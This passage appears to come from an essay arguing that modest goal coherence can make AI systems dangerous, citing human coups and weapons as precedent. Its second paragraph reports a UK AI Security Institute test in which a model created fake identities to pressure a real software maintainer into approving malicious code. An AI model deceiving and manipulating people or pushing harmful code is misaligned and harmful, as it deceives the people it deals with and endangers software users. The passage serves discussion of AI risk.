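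The moderate level of coherence may still be enough to make a system dangerous. No physical system can maximise a utility function perfectly, and Grace thinks people probably don't come very close. Yet they seem "enough like utility-maximizers already to be alarming". People are often inconsistent, but some have organised coups and built nuclear weapons. If human-level coherence is sufficient, a very capable AI system would not need centuries of selection to become dangerous.

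Smaller harms require even less coherence. Bot Mutiny reports that in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm. The model had to keep to one purpose for no longer than a single task, and training on long tasks already rewards that.
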